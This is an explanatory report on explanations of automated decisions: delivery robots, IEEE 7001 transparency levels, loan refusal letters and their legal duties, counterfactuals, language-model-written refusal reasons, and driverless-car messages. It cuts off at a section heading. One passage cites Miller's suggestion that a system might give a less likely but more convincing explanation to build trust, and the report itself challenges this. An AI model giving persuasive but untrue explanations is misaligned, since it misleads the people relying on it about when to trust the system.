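The person giving an explanation may benefit from one kind more than another. Malle points out that a racquetball player who hits an opponent tends to say something like "I didn't see you", which presents the blow as an accident and reduces the blame. A manufacturer might likewise prefer "the sensor failed" to "the software judged that it was safe to continue". Either could be true, but they direct attention to different people and repairs.

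A robot's explanations can also affect how much people blame each other. After an observational study of a hospital delivery robot, Kim and Hinds ran an experiment (*Who Should I Blame?*, 2006) that varied how autonomous a robot was and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and blame, and gave less to themselves and the other participants. When the robot explained itself, people blamed the other participants less, but they did not blame the robot any less.

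### Different people have different decisions to make

When Kahneman and Tversky asked people to imagine being relatives of the teenager who drove the truck in the story of Mr Jones, more of them wished that the teenager had acted differently. The facts were the same, but the question mattered to them for a different reason. Leue and colleagues accordingly include both a target group and a goal in their definition of an explanation.

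People who ask why the delivery robot stopped need the answer for different practical purposes. A nurse who cannot tell a normal stop from a fault doesn't know whether to wait, clear the corridor or call an engineer. An accident investigator needs evidence that will stand up to challenge, not quick reassurance.

| Who asks | What they must decide | Which kind of answer serves them |
|---|---|---|
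| Nurse using the robot | Whether to wait, move something or call for help | Whether the stop is normal, and what differs from the times when the robot keeps going |
| Patient in the corridor | Whether it is safe to walk past | A clear sign of what the robot is doing and will do next |
| Safety certifier | Whether to approve the robot for use | How it behaves across many situations, with test results |
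| Accident investigator | What to change so that the accident does not happen again | A cause established from the log and tested by replay |
| Lawyer or expert witness | Who is responsible, and whether they took proper care | The investigator's findings, and records of how the company assessed and managed the risk |

The rows match the five groups in the draft standard that *IEEE P7001* describes. IEEE published the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, in March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The final version's levels for each group range from minimally acceptable to stringent, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The draft's levels for robots show how much the groups' needs differ.

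| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings that they can play back |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
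| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | The robot's reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help them to visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it. This isn't always true of the levels for users, since a designer can give them an interactive guide without a manual. The draft's first requirement for bystanders is that people are unlikely to mistake the robot for anything other than a machine. At the lower levels, certifiers get documents about testing, and at the higher ones they may get source code and details of the training data. The levels for lawyers concern the company more than the robot, including how the company manages quality and assesses ethical risks.

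A robot could comply with the draft by reaching level 1 for a single group. A hospital robot with a good manual and no log would comply, for example, though an investigator could learn very little from it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that saying only that a system complies would be misleading, and want manufacturers to report the level for each group.

More transparency is not always better. In one worked example, a fictional company, nextVac, designs a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. It decides against a "why did you just do that?" function because the robot has only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds are enough to indicate. It also decides not to log the robot's reasons, since the robot does not learn. Both decisions seem sensible for a simple cleaner. They would be much harder to defend for a delivery robot with a learned model in place of its stop rule, because nobody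 could work out its reasons afterwards from a short list of behaviours.

Some people need an answer that fits none of these rows. Someone refused a loan may want a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different to change the decision. Experiments with passengers in automated cars suggest that the timing of an explanation also matters.

### Workers who explain decisions they did not make

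Many people never ask the system itself why it did something, because they deal with it through another person. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean minibus-style service run by Hyundai Motor Group. Software groups passengers into vehicles and sets each vehicle's route and drop-off order. The service launched in two cities in 2021, and the interviews took place 18 to 22 months after each launch.

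When the software adds a detour, passengers ask the driver why. The drivers have little training in how the software decides and little access to its reasons, so they improvise. One told passengers the route had changed because a new passenger had joined. Another said the service pools riders, so routes get adjusted. A third said the route was the most efficient overall.

These answers differ in how much they explain. The first cites a specific event, and may well be right if a new booking appeared just before the route changed. The second would be equally true of a journey with no detour, so it does not explain the detour. The third is a claim about the software's calculation, which the driver cannot check. Sohn and colleagues warn that such explanations may differ from the system's logic, but they did not compare the drivers' explanations with the software's actual reasons, so nobody knows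 how often the drivers were right.

Drivers also had reasons to give an answer whether or not they knew one. Passengers rate each ride, the ratings count in drivers' evaluations, and a driver with no convincing explanation risked becoming the target of a complaint. One driver apologised for delays as if responsible for them, so that passengers would not delete the app. Others watched the mirror for annoyed faces or took shortcuts to make up time. The system's log might record a shortcut as a departure from the route without recording why the driver took it, which could make a helpful driver look disobedient.

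The study covers one service and relies on drivers' self-reports. But the same thing could happen wherever staff deliver a computer's decision. One example Sohn and colleagues suggest is bank employees who tell applicants about automated refusals. Giving such staff the main reason for each decision would help more than training them to sound confident.

### When a satisfying answer is false

The drivers' situation shows a problem with designing explanations around what people like. People prefer simple explanations that fit what they already believe, and the true explanation may not be simple or fit those beliefs. Miller describes an experiment in which Lombrozo asked people to explain a patient's symptoms by either one disease or several. People chose the single disease when they had no information about how common the diseases were. When Lombrozo gave them figures that made the combination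 more likely, the preference weakened, but the combination had to be much more likely before people would choose it. A system that learned to give the explanations its users rated highest could therefore learn to leave out a real second cause.

Miller accepts that the person explaining and the person asking may have different goals. Miller writes that if the aim is to make people trust a system, it may sometimes be better to give a less likely explanation that is more convincing. This is hard to reconcile with the IEEE draft's requirement of honesty. It would also serve the nurse badly, because she needs to know when not to trust the robot.

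Even the draft's requirement could be difficult to enforce. An assessor can easily see that a robot has a "why did you just do that?" function, but has to check whether its answers are accurate by comparing them with what happened inside the robot. The working group that wrote the draft discussed whether a system should interpret its own behaviour at all, since interpretation could introduce errors that a plain log would not contain. Winfield and colleagues also cite a study in which tools for explaining a model made people over-confident in it.

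People may learn less from an explanation that is accurate but leaves things out. Kulesza and others tested this with explanations of song recommendations. Explanations that covered all the causes but contained errors improved people's understanding more than accurate ones that left causes out, although they also reduced trust. Accurate and complete explanations worked best but took more effort to read. The study does not show that errors are harmless, because the participants had little to lose from a bad song.

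Contrastive explanations partly solve this problem, because a narrow question can have an answer that is both short and faithful. If the robot's screen reads "I stopped instead of going round because the trolley on the left blocked the way", an engineer can replay the situation without the trolley and see whether the robot goes round. Neither a passenger in a shared minibus nor its driver can run such a test.

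## What does a person refused a loan need to be told?

People refused a loan usually can't question the software or rerun it with one detail changed, so the refusal letter may be all they have to go on. They may want to find out whether the lender made an error or discriminated, contest the refusal, or succeed next time. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists much the same aims. A true statement can help with one of these aims without helping with the others.

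A hypothetical lender gives applicants one point for every £1,000 of income and five points for every full year in their current job, and lends to anyone with at least 55 points. One applicant earns £30,000 and has been in her job for five years, so she should score 55. But her file wrongly lists her as having been there for two, so she scores 40 and the lender turns her down.

| What the letter contains | Finding the error | Contesting the refusal | Succeeding next time |
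|---|---|---|---|
| "Length of employment" | She knows which entry to check, but not what it is | She can ask the lender to check it | She doesn't know how long is long enough |
| "With an income of £45,000, you would have been approved" | No help, because her income is correct in the file | No help | A clear target, but a needless one |
| "Even with an income of £40,000, you would have been refused" | A hint that something else counted against her | Little help | A warning that a small raise won't be enough |
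| The details in her file | She sees the wrong number | She can prove that it is wrong | No target |
| The full scoring rule | She works out that she should have passed | She can show the calculation | She can compare every route |

All of these would accurately describe what the lender did. Although the income target looks the most helpful, it could lead her to seek a £15,000 raise when she only needed proof of her start date.

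The full rule would help her most here, but real credit models can combine many factors. Lenders also want to protect their models from competitors and from applicants who might manipulate them. Unless lenders switch to simpler models, as some critics want, most applicants will get a partial explanation, and someone will have to choose what it includes.

### What lenders must disclose

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to state its *principal reasons*, the main factors behind the refusal. The reasons must be specific. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the Act, they must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. In practice, lenders give no more than four reasons. They do not have to explain how or why a factor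 counted. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) note in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a letter may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

Neither the Act nor the regulation defines what makes a reason "principal". The official interpretation gives two example methods. A lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. If people who just passed at the imaginary lender typically earned £30,000 and had five years in their jobs, the first method would identify length of employment. That would at least point the applicant to the mistaken entry. If the mistake were in a credit report, a separate US law would also entitle her to a free copy and let her dispute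 its contents.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the agency responsible for Regulation B, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that these duties apply in full to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew both in May 2025, along with much of its other guidance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the Act or the official interpretation. A rule the bureau published in April 2026 also kept the duty to give reasons, but it removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned practices that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Lenders must therefore still give applicants accurate reasons, however complicated their models are, but applicants who suspect discrimination have lost one legal argument that those reasons might have supported.

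The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not amount to a legally binding right to an explanation. But in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data.

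The Court held that handing over the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a company might meet the requirement by telling people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

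Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a company bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision does not have to be fully automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The company must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

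*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's technical requirements for such systems until 2 December 2027. These include the logging rules that the Commission proposed delaying in November 2025. It is less clear when people can rely on Article 86, because it is in a different part of the Act, originally due to apply from August 2026.

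None of these laws requires a lender to tell applicants how to succeed next time. US legislators hoped the reasons would educate applicants, and the Court's suggestion about different data comes close to such advice. But a lender can comply with the US rules by listing accurate factors that the applicant doesn't know how to change.

### How a lender picks the reasons

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor, so a lender can see where an applicant lost them. A learned model often has no fixed points for each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way around this problem in 2022, and the bank later applied for a patent on it.

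One method compares the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. It replaces the reference profile's values with the applicant's one factor at a time and measures how much each replacement raises the risk score. Since the order of the replacements can affect the results, it repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each factor. Each factor's average is its *Shapley value*, and these values add up to the difference in risk score between the two profiles. The refusal letter lists the factors with the highest values.

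Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this omits the most useful correction. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent applications for credit add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. In each order, whichever member of the interacting pair comes first adds nothing, and the other adds 4. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

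| Factor | Shapley value | How far the risk score falls if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications for credit | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. But correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by more than correcting either factor in the letter. If approval required the score to fall by 3.5, paying down a credit card would be enough, but correcting only one of the listed factors would not. And if the lender had the wrong figure for credit use, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

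The arithmetic is correct, but Shapley values divide responsibility for the difference between two profiles, and this applicant wants to know which change would make the most difference. The regulation does not specify which of these meanings of "principal" applies. A letter listing four reasons would solve the problem here, but only because the example has four factors.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for this applicant. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors would score zero even though together they caused the refusal. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the aim of helping applicants is a reason against using the Shapley ranking, but doesn't determine what should replace it.

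An applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, so the reference profile should be that of someone who only just qualified. The Wells Fargo method allows this, but the researchers' illustration uses a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every factor. A refusal letter based on that profile could list a factor on which the applicant was already good enough.

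### Why tests of faithfulness disagree

Shanklin and colleagues show that standard tests of how faithful an explanation is to the model can each rank a different explanation first, so a regulator may not be able to settle such questions by testing. In their example, a model uses four features to produce a score of 20, and three explanations weight those features differently. The table identifies each explanation by the two features it weights most heavily.

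| Features with the most weight | Error when predicting the effect of removing each feature (lower is better) | Score with only these two features (higher is better) | Fall in score without these two features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 7 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 6 | 19 |

Removing features 1 to 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the top explanation predicts these numbers exactly. But features 1 and 2 together produce almost none of the score without the other two. Features 2 and 3 produce the most of any pair, but that is only 7 of the 20 points. Removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the score most, even though these two have the smallest effects when removed individually.

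These results do not conflict, because the tests measure different things: whether an explanation predicts small changes, whether the highlighted features are enough to produce the score, and whether the score depends on them. A bare list of features does not state any of these things. Shanklin and colleagues argue that people should therefore choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose. Someone who plans to reapply needs to know whether the refusal depended on the listed factors. A lender that reports only that its letters passed a faithfulness test has not shown that they give applicants this information.

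### Counterfactual explanations

The statement that an income of £45,000 would have led to approval is a counterfactual explanation, and Wachter and colleagues use almost the same example. Such an explanation does not require the applicant to understand the model or the lender to reveal it.

To find such an explanation, a computer searches for the smallest change to the applicant's details that would produce the desired result. It looks for altered details that minimise

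λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

Here, *x* is the applicant's real details, *x*′ is the altered details, *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the altered details, and *y*′ is the score the applicant needs. The first term is large when *f*(*x*′) is far from *y*′, and the second term measures how far the altered details are from the real ones. The computer raises λ, the weight on the first term, until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

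The distance *d* has to combine pounds, years and other units. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = sum over all features *k* of |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance between people's values for a feature and the median value of that feature. This formula also tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which makes them easier to follow.

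Now suppose that the imaginary lender's file is correct and the applicant has been in her job for only two years. She has 40 points and needs 15 more, which she could get from £15,000 of extra income or three more years in the job. If the MADs are £10,000 and four years, the distances are 1.5 and 0.75, so the lender would tell her to stay in her job for three more years. If incomes vary more among the lender's customers and their MAD is £25,000, the distance for income falls to 0.6, and the lender would tell the same applicant, under the same scoring rule, to earn £45,000 instead.

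Barocas and colleagues criticise this way of comparing features. The spread of incomes in a lender's data does not show how hard it is for a particular person to earn more. One applicant may easily find a better-paid job, while another may find it impossible because they have a sick relative to care for.

They also point out that people cannot change a feature directly. They take actions, which often change several features at once.

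| What the applicant does | Income | Years in job | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the suggested raise immediately | £45,000 | 2 | 55 | Approved |
| Takes a new job at the suggested salary | £45,000 | 0 | 45 | Refused |
| Stays for two years and gets a small raise | £35,000 | 4 | 55 | Approved |

If the letter mentioned only income, an applicant who changed jobs to earn more would follow the advice exactly and still be refused. She might not know that length of employment also counted. An applicant who stayed in her job longer would be approved with a third of the suggested raise.

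Counterfactuals can mislead people in other ways. Without special constraints, a model may learn that two to four years in a job is better than five or more, so an applicant who stays longer than recommended could end up worse off. The lender may also retrain the model before the applicant is ready to reapply. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who made the recommended changes would get the loan even if the model had changed. This would protect applicants from changes to the model, but lenders would have to honour old criteria even in a recession.

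Many lenders decide what interest rate to charge as well as whether to lend. A lender might tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan without mentioning that different changes would lead to a cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues note that the lender can choose which target to present, including the one that earns it the most.

Wachter and colleagues recommend offering applicants several counterfactuals so that they can choose a route that suits them. But the more routes a lender discloses, the more it reveals about its model. It could instead tailor its advice to each applicant by collecting information about their health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this a paradox, because collecting that information would invade people's privacy, while explanations are supposed to give them more control over their lives.

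### What one letter can reveal about discrimination

In 1976, a US Senate committee argued that lenders would be less likely to discriminate if they had to explain their decisions. For this to work, a refusal letter has to give the factors that actually counted against the applicant, even if nobody could change them. A counterfactual search for the easiest change that would have reversed the decision can leave those factors out. Barocas and colleagues warn that it might conceal that a decision largely depended on race, and lead applicants to believe that the outcome had been under their control.

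Wachter and colleagues showed the value and limits of counterfactuals with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They chose data known to produce models biased against black students, and asked what would have to change for each student to have an average predicted score. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the counterfactuals changed black students' race to white but did not change white students' race. This showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

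A counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't prove that race played no part in the decision, because a smaller change to another feature may have been enough to reverse it. The counterfactual also depends on the formula used to measure the size of a change. When the formula ignored the different scales of grades and exam scores, one student's counterfactual included a negative grade average. Wachter and colleagues accept that large-scale statistics are likely to be better than individual explanations at finding systematic bias.

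*Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) calculates the least effort each refused mortgage applicant would need to gain approval, using an effort score for each possible change. In the mortgage data, refused women needed more effort than refused men, even when the model met standard fairness tests based on its predictions. A single refusal letter can't show this inequality, because an applicant who must increase her income by $400 and another who needs only $200 more might both receive the same accurate reason, "income".

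Training the model to reduce this gap cut it by more than half and changed the model's predictions only modestly. A version that also modelled how one change affects others cut the gap by over 90 per cent, but it was less accurate and had higher expected losses. The size of the gap depends on how difficult the researchers assumed each change to be, which may not match the difficulty applicants face. Still, a regulator could run this comparison across thousands of applicants, which an applicant who sees only one letter cannot do.

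### When a true reason leads to a second refusal

Language models increasingly write the explanations people receive from systems with fixed rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, November 2026) tested whether people could reverse a decision by acting on such explanations. It covered rules for US benefits and access to computer systems, not loans.

In one case, a family applying for public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, received the rules and the application and explained that the family's assets were too high. This is true, and the model cited the correct regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the housing authority would refuse it because of the home.

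Arunkumar V counts an explanation as giving *recourse* if changing the facts it cites, but not the request itself, could reverse the decision. In six of the seven rule systems, when several reasons for refusal applied, a single correct reason failed to give recourse in at least 95 per cent of cases, because correcting it would have left another reason in place. In the seventh, a set of access rules, the reasons shared a fact, so changing that fact resolved all of them.

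Twenty language models then wrote a total of 141,750 explanations for refusals from these systems. The results varied widely on the refusals chosen because they had more than one reason.

| Models | Explanations that gave recourse |
|---|---|
| Open models with 8 to 21 billion weights | 23% to 70% |
| Open models with 27 to 32 billion weights | 44% to 97% |
| Frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 92% to 99% |

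Almost all the failures would pass an ordinary check for accuracy. Of the explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, 37 per cent would still have left the person refused. Even the frontier models had difficulty when there were four or more independent reasons, giving recourse in an average of 84 per cent of those cases, compared with 12 per cent for the smallest models.

Other language models did not detect the problem when Arunkumar V asked them whether the reasons were correct. They gave high marks to between 84 and 89 per cent of explanations, and their marks were little better than chance at separating explanations that gave recourse from those that didn't. When the question was instead whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts in the explanation, GPT-6 Luna ranked an explanation that gave recourse above one that didn't 97 per cent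 of the time. Another model did so only 67 per cent of the time, so a lender or agency would have to test the model it chose before relying on this check.

The most effective remedies were simple. Asking for every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had scored below 90 per cent, by 14 to 61 percentage points. When software worked out all the reasons and gave them to three of the smaller models, their explanations gave recourse 95 per cent of the time. Asking these three models to tell the person exactly what to change made almost no difference.

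The measure is also easy to satisfy, because it only requires that some change to the cited facts would work. When 13 models wrote to the applicant, the specific changes they proposed would have succeeded in only 8 to 56 per cent of cases. In the three benefit systems, between 45 and 86 per cent of the possible refusals with several reasons depended on facts the applicant could not change, such as citizenship. These percentages count possible combinations of facts, not real applicants. A truthful letter in these cases would have to say that no change would help, and the study did not measure whether the models would say so.

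The same thing can happen with a loan, depending on how the lender decides. In a points system, a high income can make up for a short time in a job, so fixing one shortfall may be enough. A lender that also applies fixed limits, such as a minimum income and a ban on recent bankrupts, works much more like the housing authority. Arunkumar V points out that a US lender could follow the official guidance that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and still leave out a reason that would cause the next refusal. The lender could at least warn the applicant that other factors would also have led to a refusal.

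### What applicants find useful

Researchers have studied applicants much less than methods for producing explanations. Arunkumar V cites experiments by Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) in which lists of reasons helped people to obtain recourse as often as counterfactuals did. This result is a reason to be less enthusiastic about counterfactuals, but each refusal in the experiments had only one reason, so they did not test the problem that the housing family faced.

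*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) tested "even if" explanations, which describe a change that would not have helped. Someone who asked for $70,000 might learn that the bank would have refused even a $10,000 loan. This could save the applicant from reapplying for a smaller sum, but it does not identify the obstacle. The paper's method therefore adds the factor that best accounts for the refusal, such as a poor credit score.

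Fifteen people compared explanations with and without this addition for 32 imaginary loan decisions, and chose the one they thought would be more useful to the customer. They preferred the fuller version 80 per cent of the time for refusals and 69 per cent for approvals. The fuller version contained everything in the shorter one, so this result is not surprising. Aryal and Keane measured what people preferred on behalf of someone else, not whether the explanations helped anyone get a loan. The earlier evidence on satisfying but false explanations shows that preference is a poor substitute for measuring whether an explanation helps.

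Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old loan applicant whose bank tells her to increase her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. Like most applicants would be likely to, she assumes that saving more than the target will not hurt, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earning a little more. Both assumptions may be false for a complicated model, and only the bank can check them.

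They propose that lenders attach an *explanation card* to their advice, stating how far it can be trusted. Their sample card, which comes from a simple model trained on old German credit data, tells an applicant to open a savings account with 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, any larger amount will also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change of job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision.

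A bare counterfactual omits details like the warning about the checking account. Someone who went to a bank to open a savings account might easily open a checking account on the same visit, and the advice would then no longer be guaranteed to apply. The card also makes the lender responsible for finding such conditions, so applicants don't have to guess them. For a very complicated model, the card might show that the advice holds only within a tiny range, which would be disappointing but worth knowing before spending two years saving.

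Günther and colleagues have not yet tested their cards on applicants. The sample card also makes no allowance for errors in the lender's file. To help someone whose lender has recorded two years of employment instead of five, the card would need to print the details the lender used.

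## What do passengers and other road users need to know about a vehicle's manoeuvre?

People in and around a moving car may have only a second or two to use an explanation, whereas a loan applicant can study a refusal letter for weeks. Passengers, pedestrians, developers and regulators have different amounts of time, and Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* that these groups also need different amounts of detail.

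Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 30 mph along a clear road when a ball rolls out from behind a parked truck. The taxi brakes hard and stops in about two seconds. Its passenger is looking at a phone, another car is following, and a pedestrian is waiting to cross 25 metres ahead.

| Who | What they need to know | How long they have to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Driver behind | That the taxi is braking, and how hard | One to two seconds |
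| Pedestrian | Whether the taxi will stay where it is while they cross | About two seconds as it slows down, then as long as it waits |
| Passenger | Whether this is normal, and whether to do anything | No time before the taxi brakes, then the rest of the trip |

The driver behind a braking car has the least use for the reason it is braking. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) uses traffic data in which drivers most often follow one to two seconds behind the car in front. If both cars brake equally hard from the same speed, the driver behind has to start braking within that time to avoid a collision. Reading or hearing "Braking because a ball has rolled into the road" would take about that long, so brake lights are much more useful.

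The pedestrian can see the taxi stop but not whether it is about to set off again. The reason it stopped matters, because a taxi that stopped for the ball may move as soon as the ball has gone, while one that stopped for the pedestrian should wait. The passenger can't steer or brake, so an explanation only helps them decide whether to carry on as normal, call for help or get out. The main experiments on such explanations tested people inside the car, and much less is known about what helps people outside it.

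### What the car is doing, or why

Some cars brake automatically but leave the steering to a driver. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) tested what such a car should tell the driver. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course, and the car braked by itself when debris or a jaywalker suddenly appeared. One group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the last heard nothing. There was about a second between the message and the braking.

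Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, going over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both what it was doing and why drove most safely, going over the edge 1.06 times on average, but they also felt the most anxious, annoyed and frustrated. Drivers felt best about hearing only the reason, but they drove no better or worse than those who heard nothing.

Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering, and that the longest message gave drivers too much to process at once, which would explain why they disliked it. The experiment tested neither explanation. It measured six aspects of driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant difference only in how often drivers went over the road edge. Testing six measures makes it more likely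 that a single significant result is due to chance.

The conflict between safety and comfort matters most when a driver shares control. Koo and colleagues recommend giving both pieces of information in critical situations, even though drivers find this annoying. The passenger in the driverless taxi cannot steer, so the longer message would not improve safety and might still have its drawbacks. "Obstacle ahead" would be better for that passenger, although the experiment tested students as drivers, and passengers may react differently.

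### When to speak, and whether to speak at all

The University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* describes an experiment in which a self-driving car encountered situations such as an approaching police vehicle or a swerving car. Explanations increased drivers' trust only if the car gave them before it acted. A car can explain a planned lane change in advance, but it can rarely do so for a sudden brake. At 30 mph, a taxi would travel another 27 metres if it gave a two-second explanation before braking.

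After an emergency stop, the taxi can speak immediately, speak later or say nothing. *When 2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested these options on 41 people who rode in a virtual driverless car while watching the road, using a phone on and off, or watching a video. In one version, the car spoke as soon as any of six events happened. In the other, it spoke immediately only about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before reporting a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, roadworks or a mild slowdown.

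On a seven-point scale, participants rated the selective car 2.14 for how much it interrupted them, compared with 3.71 for the car that always spoke. But they also found the selective car's communication less useful, rating it 3.71 compared with 4.51. Average trust in the two cars was almost identical.

Participants found delayed messages about as useful as immediate ones and less of an interruption, but they found silence less useful. They thought silence about the mild slowdown was more appropriate than a message, perhaps because they were watching a video and the slowdown hardly mattered. When a pedestrian crossed in front of them, they thought silence was no more appropriate than speech, and it lowered the usefulness score from 4.71 to 2.39. They were watching the road and could see the pedestrian, but some said a short message would show that the car had noticed too. People who had less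 trust in self-driving cars at the start tended to prefer the car that always spoke.

This suggests giving the taxi's passenger a few words as soon as possible, with more detail later or on request. The evidence is indirect, because none of the six events was a sudden brake and all of the participants were between 19 and 30. Each event compared immediate speech with only one alternative, so it is unclear whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have been better than silence. The ratings may also partly reflect the participants' impression of the whole ride. Participants found the emergency-vehicle message slightly more of an interruption in the selective version, although its wording and timing were the same in both.

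People who use real driverless taxis also want to know more about what the car is doing. Deng and He (2026), in *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, interviewed 18 users in China and took 22 rides in three cities. The users complained about gaps in transparency and did not know what to do in an emergency, so they wanted the car to explain its actions and offer emergency support. Some felt anxious because they had no control, while others thought the cars were safer than human drivers because they drove cautiously and obeyed the law. The interviewees were all aged between 19 and 29, and 16 of them had used the same service, Apollo Go. The interviews do not show whether the explanations and support they wanted would have helped them.

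### How much detail to give

A vague message such as "Stopping because of a vehicle" may be correct even if the software cannot tell a van from a bus. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) investigated what happens when more specific messages reveal such mistakes. In the study, 39 people each took three virtual rides of about four minutes. On one ride, the car used vague terms such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". On the other two, it named what it had detected. On one of these rides, 1 of its 22 messages contained an error; on the other, 12 of 24 did. For example, it called a pedestrian a cyclist.

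| Messages | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, about 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

These are average scores out of seven. With specific messages, passengers felt significantly less safe and more anxious when half of the messages were wrong than when only one was. The paper's abstract reports that passengers felt safer with specific messages when errors were rare, but the scores for the vague rides and the mostly correct ones differ by only 0.04, not a statistically significant amount. The number of visible errors therefore mattered much more than the amount of detail. The experiment tested only two error rates, so it can't show how many errors passengers will tolerate.

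This loss of confidence would have been appropriate if the errors had reflected a problem with the car's driving, but they did not. The researchers had added them to the messages, and the car obeyed the rules and avoided collisions on all three rides. A passenger who decided that the car was driving dangerously would have been wrong, but had no way to know that.

On a real road, a car that got half its messages wrong would probably have a serious fault. In the Tempe crash, the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian were part of the reason it failed to predict her path. Passengers would be right to trust such a car less, and vague messages would only make them trust it more than they should. One passenger in the experiment felt that a car that said "vehicle" instead of "van" understood its surroundings better, although a car that could not tell the two apart would also have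 said "vehicle".

The type of error matters as well. Mistaking a car for a van will rarely change how the taxi should follow it, but mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist could be more serious, because the taxi has to predict where they will go and cyclists usually move faster. Passengers can't be expected to know which errors affect the driving. Researchers could test whether passengers' reactions are reasonable by running an experiment in which only some kinds of error come before bad driving. If passengers lost as much confidence after the harmless errors, the loss would be partly due to giving them too much detail.

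A company can report errors to its engineers without telling passengers, but hiding a high error rate from people deciding whether to get into the car would be harder to defend.

### Explaining driving by its purpose

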